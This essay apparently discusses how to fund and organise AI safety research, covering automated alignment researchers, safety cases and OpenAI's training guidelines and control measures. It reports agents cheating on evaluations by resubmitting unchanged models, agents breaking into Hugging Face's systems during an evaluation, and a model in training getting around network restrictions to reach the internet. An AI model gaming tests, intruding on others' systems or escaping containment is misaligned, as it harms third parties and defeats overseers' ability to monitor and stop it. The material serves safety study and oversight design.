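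The list includes both strategies. The part about building systems follows the usual top-down order in safety engineering, in which people specify what a system should do, design it, and verify that it meets the specification. The other parts include precise ways to measure risk, tests for dangerous abilities, and monitors, all of which people can develop without a complete design.

A funder can use a list that so many people can accept to check for omissions, but not to decide how to divide a budget. The list is more useful for identifying which results people would share. Song and colleagues point out "areas of mutual interest", where competing companies or countries would benefit from publishing their work, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. A funder worried about unneeded components could start with these areas, because a company is more likely to adopt a component that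 doesn't put it behind its rivals.

### Who is placed to do which work

The commenter who answered cousin_it in 2018 thought that academic journals already rewarded bottom-up work, so prizes should reward top-down work. Interpretability fits the claim about journals. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities are well suited to interpretability research because researchers can improve the techniques without the largest models and publish their findings. A paper about a better probe can be complete even if nobody knows which safe system will use the probe.

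A whole design is harder to publish in this way because an honest early version has many gaps. The debate safety case left some of its evidence boxes empty, and Dalrymple's first thesis for Safeguarded AI assumed components that nobody had built. Both came from public institutions that wanted a plan and could pay people to write one. An institute can also employ someone to revise the design when a component fails. Prizes can help too, but the first round of the AI Alignment Prize paid its six winners an average of $2,500, which wouldn't support anyone for long.

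Anthropic argued in 2023 that methods such as debate can work only on large models, which AI companies have. Outsiders may be able to prove theorems about debate, but they need a company's help to test it properly. Companies also have commercial reasons to favor some kinds of safety work, such as training with human feedback, which makes a chatbot more useful and less likely to embarrass its maker. Delaney and colleagues note that debate was too undeveloped to do the same for current products, which is a reason for outside funders to support it.

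### AI systems that do alignment research

In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic's fellows programme, Anthropic and UC Berkeley showed that AI agents can already do some of this work cheaply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

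For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the relevant research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper. After another model checked the code for rule-breaking, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. The agents knew the names of these tests but couldn't see the questions.

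The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved. If a model scored 60% on a test before training and 80% afterwards, it had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The program combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of these fractions, so that an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one test. For example, fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 average 0.6, but their geometric mean is zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

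For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents didn't know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked on only one test, the gains didn't generalize, so people still had to supply several good tests for each failure.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea for each failure. Five agents, at about $4 an hour each, would have cost roughly $130 in model fees by then, excluding the cost of the processors they used for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

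Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test and revise it, whereas the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. It is more surprising that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had used the same kind of audit that produced the score to improve its data, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

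The agents need a failure that people know about and can measure quickly. They had nothing to work on when a failure had no test, and 30 minutes of training can't reveal problems that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they don't think these agents were trying very hard to avoid detection.

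Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, including Buhl, Pfau and Irving from the debate work, argue that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks that people judge badly, because people wouldn't notice the mistakes. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using tests fixed in advance, but a company can't do that for a question such as whether debate will still work on a much more capable model.

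Automated researchers could also make a research portfolio less diverse. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic technique, which came from a well-known paper. A funder could pay for thousands of attempts and still have very little protection if that technique fails.

AI agents can now easily improve a component once somebody has defined success. If fixes become easy, people should spend more of their own time deciding which failures matter, writing the tests, and working out whether fixing those failures would make a system safe enough to use. Much of that is top-down work, so these advances favour the bottom-up strategy less than they first seem to. Automating the seL4 proof would similarly have shifted people's effort towards the specification.

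### OpenAI's call for safety cases

Developers of aircraft and nuclear power stations already write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss using them to decide whether to deploy frontier AI. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for companies to produce this kind of documentation much earlier, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

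The date is earlier because a model can do damage before anyone deploys it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached the internet.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, track whether a model recognizes tests, and set limits beyond which training can't continue. They should use their own models to attack the sandboxes that confine those models, and keep records that an agent can't alter. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

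Writing a safety case is top-down work, because a company has to start with the claim that a run is safe and ask what would make it true. OpenAI's guidelines are still closer to a list of components. A team could follow all the guidelines and still lack an argument that together they are enough to make the run safe. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines also don't cover deployment.

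By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before it could go to outside customers. The company accepted that this would slow its releases. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. The safety case has to show that the layers won't fail together. For example, if a model stopped writing down its intentions, that could both make monitoring less effective and make the model's alignment harder to judge.

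Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, have since proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to InfoCom, companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first level, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the rule. If companies adopted the rule, anyone developing a monitor would have a deadline and a known use for the monitor, which bottom-up researchers rarely have.

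Safety cases and automated researchers could easily interfere with each other. An agent that improves a model's score on a deception test may make the model more honest, but the company can then put less weight on that test as evidence. The company needs to withhold some tests from the agents, as Chen and colleagues did, and save those tests for the safety case.

### When to review a project and when to stop

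Before starting exploratory work, teams should set a date to review it, perhaps two weeks ahead, as Nanda and colleagues suggest. They should also choose a simpler method to compare it with. Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders partly because of how they compared with linear probes.

A funder should check whether it still needs a component before asking for full proposals. ARIA cancelled its £18 million award after applicants had spent months on theirs.

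Foundational research needs a review date too, even if no experiment could refute it. MIRI published its agenda in 2014 and reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. A funder could ask every two or three years whether anybody who trains or tests AI systems has used the results. A "no" at the first review wouldn't be a reason to end the work, but if the answer is still "no" after several reviews, the funder would have good reason to stop expanding it.

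The people who want to continue a dangerous experiment shouldn't be the only ones who can decide whether it continues. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the September guidelines, says that OpenAI wants several senior reviewers to examine each safety case and each reviewer to have a veto. It also wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. OpenAI's monitoring teams already follow a similar rule. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

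Someone also has to be able to carry out the decision. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the model reached the internet in September. It also describes a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to build its own off switch.

Before managers pause a project, they should write down what would allow it to resume. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The more precisely a company states such standards, the harder it is to go ahead just because the delay has become expensive.
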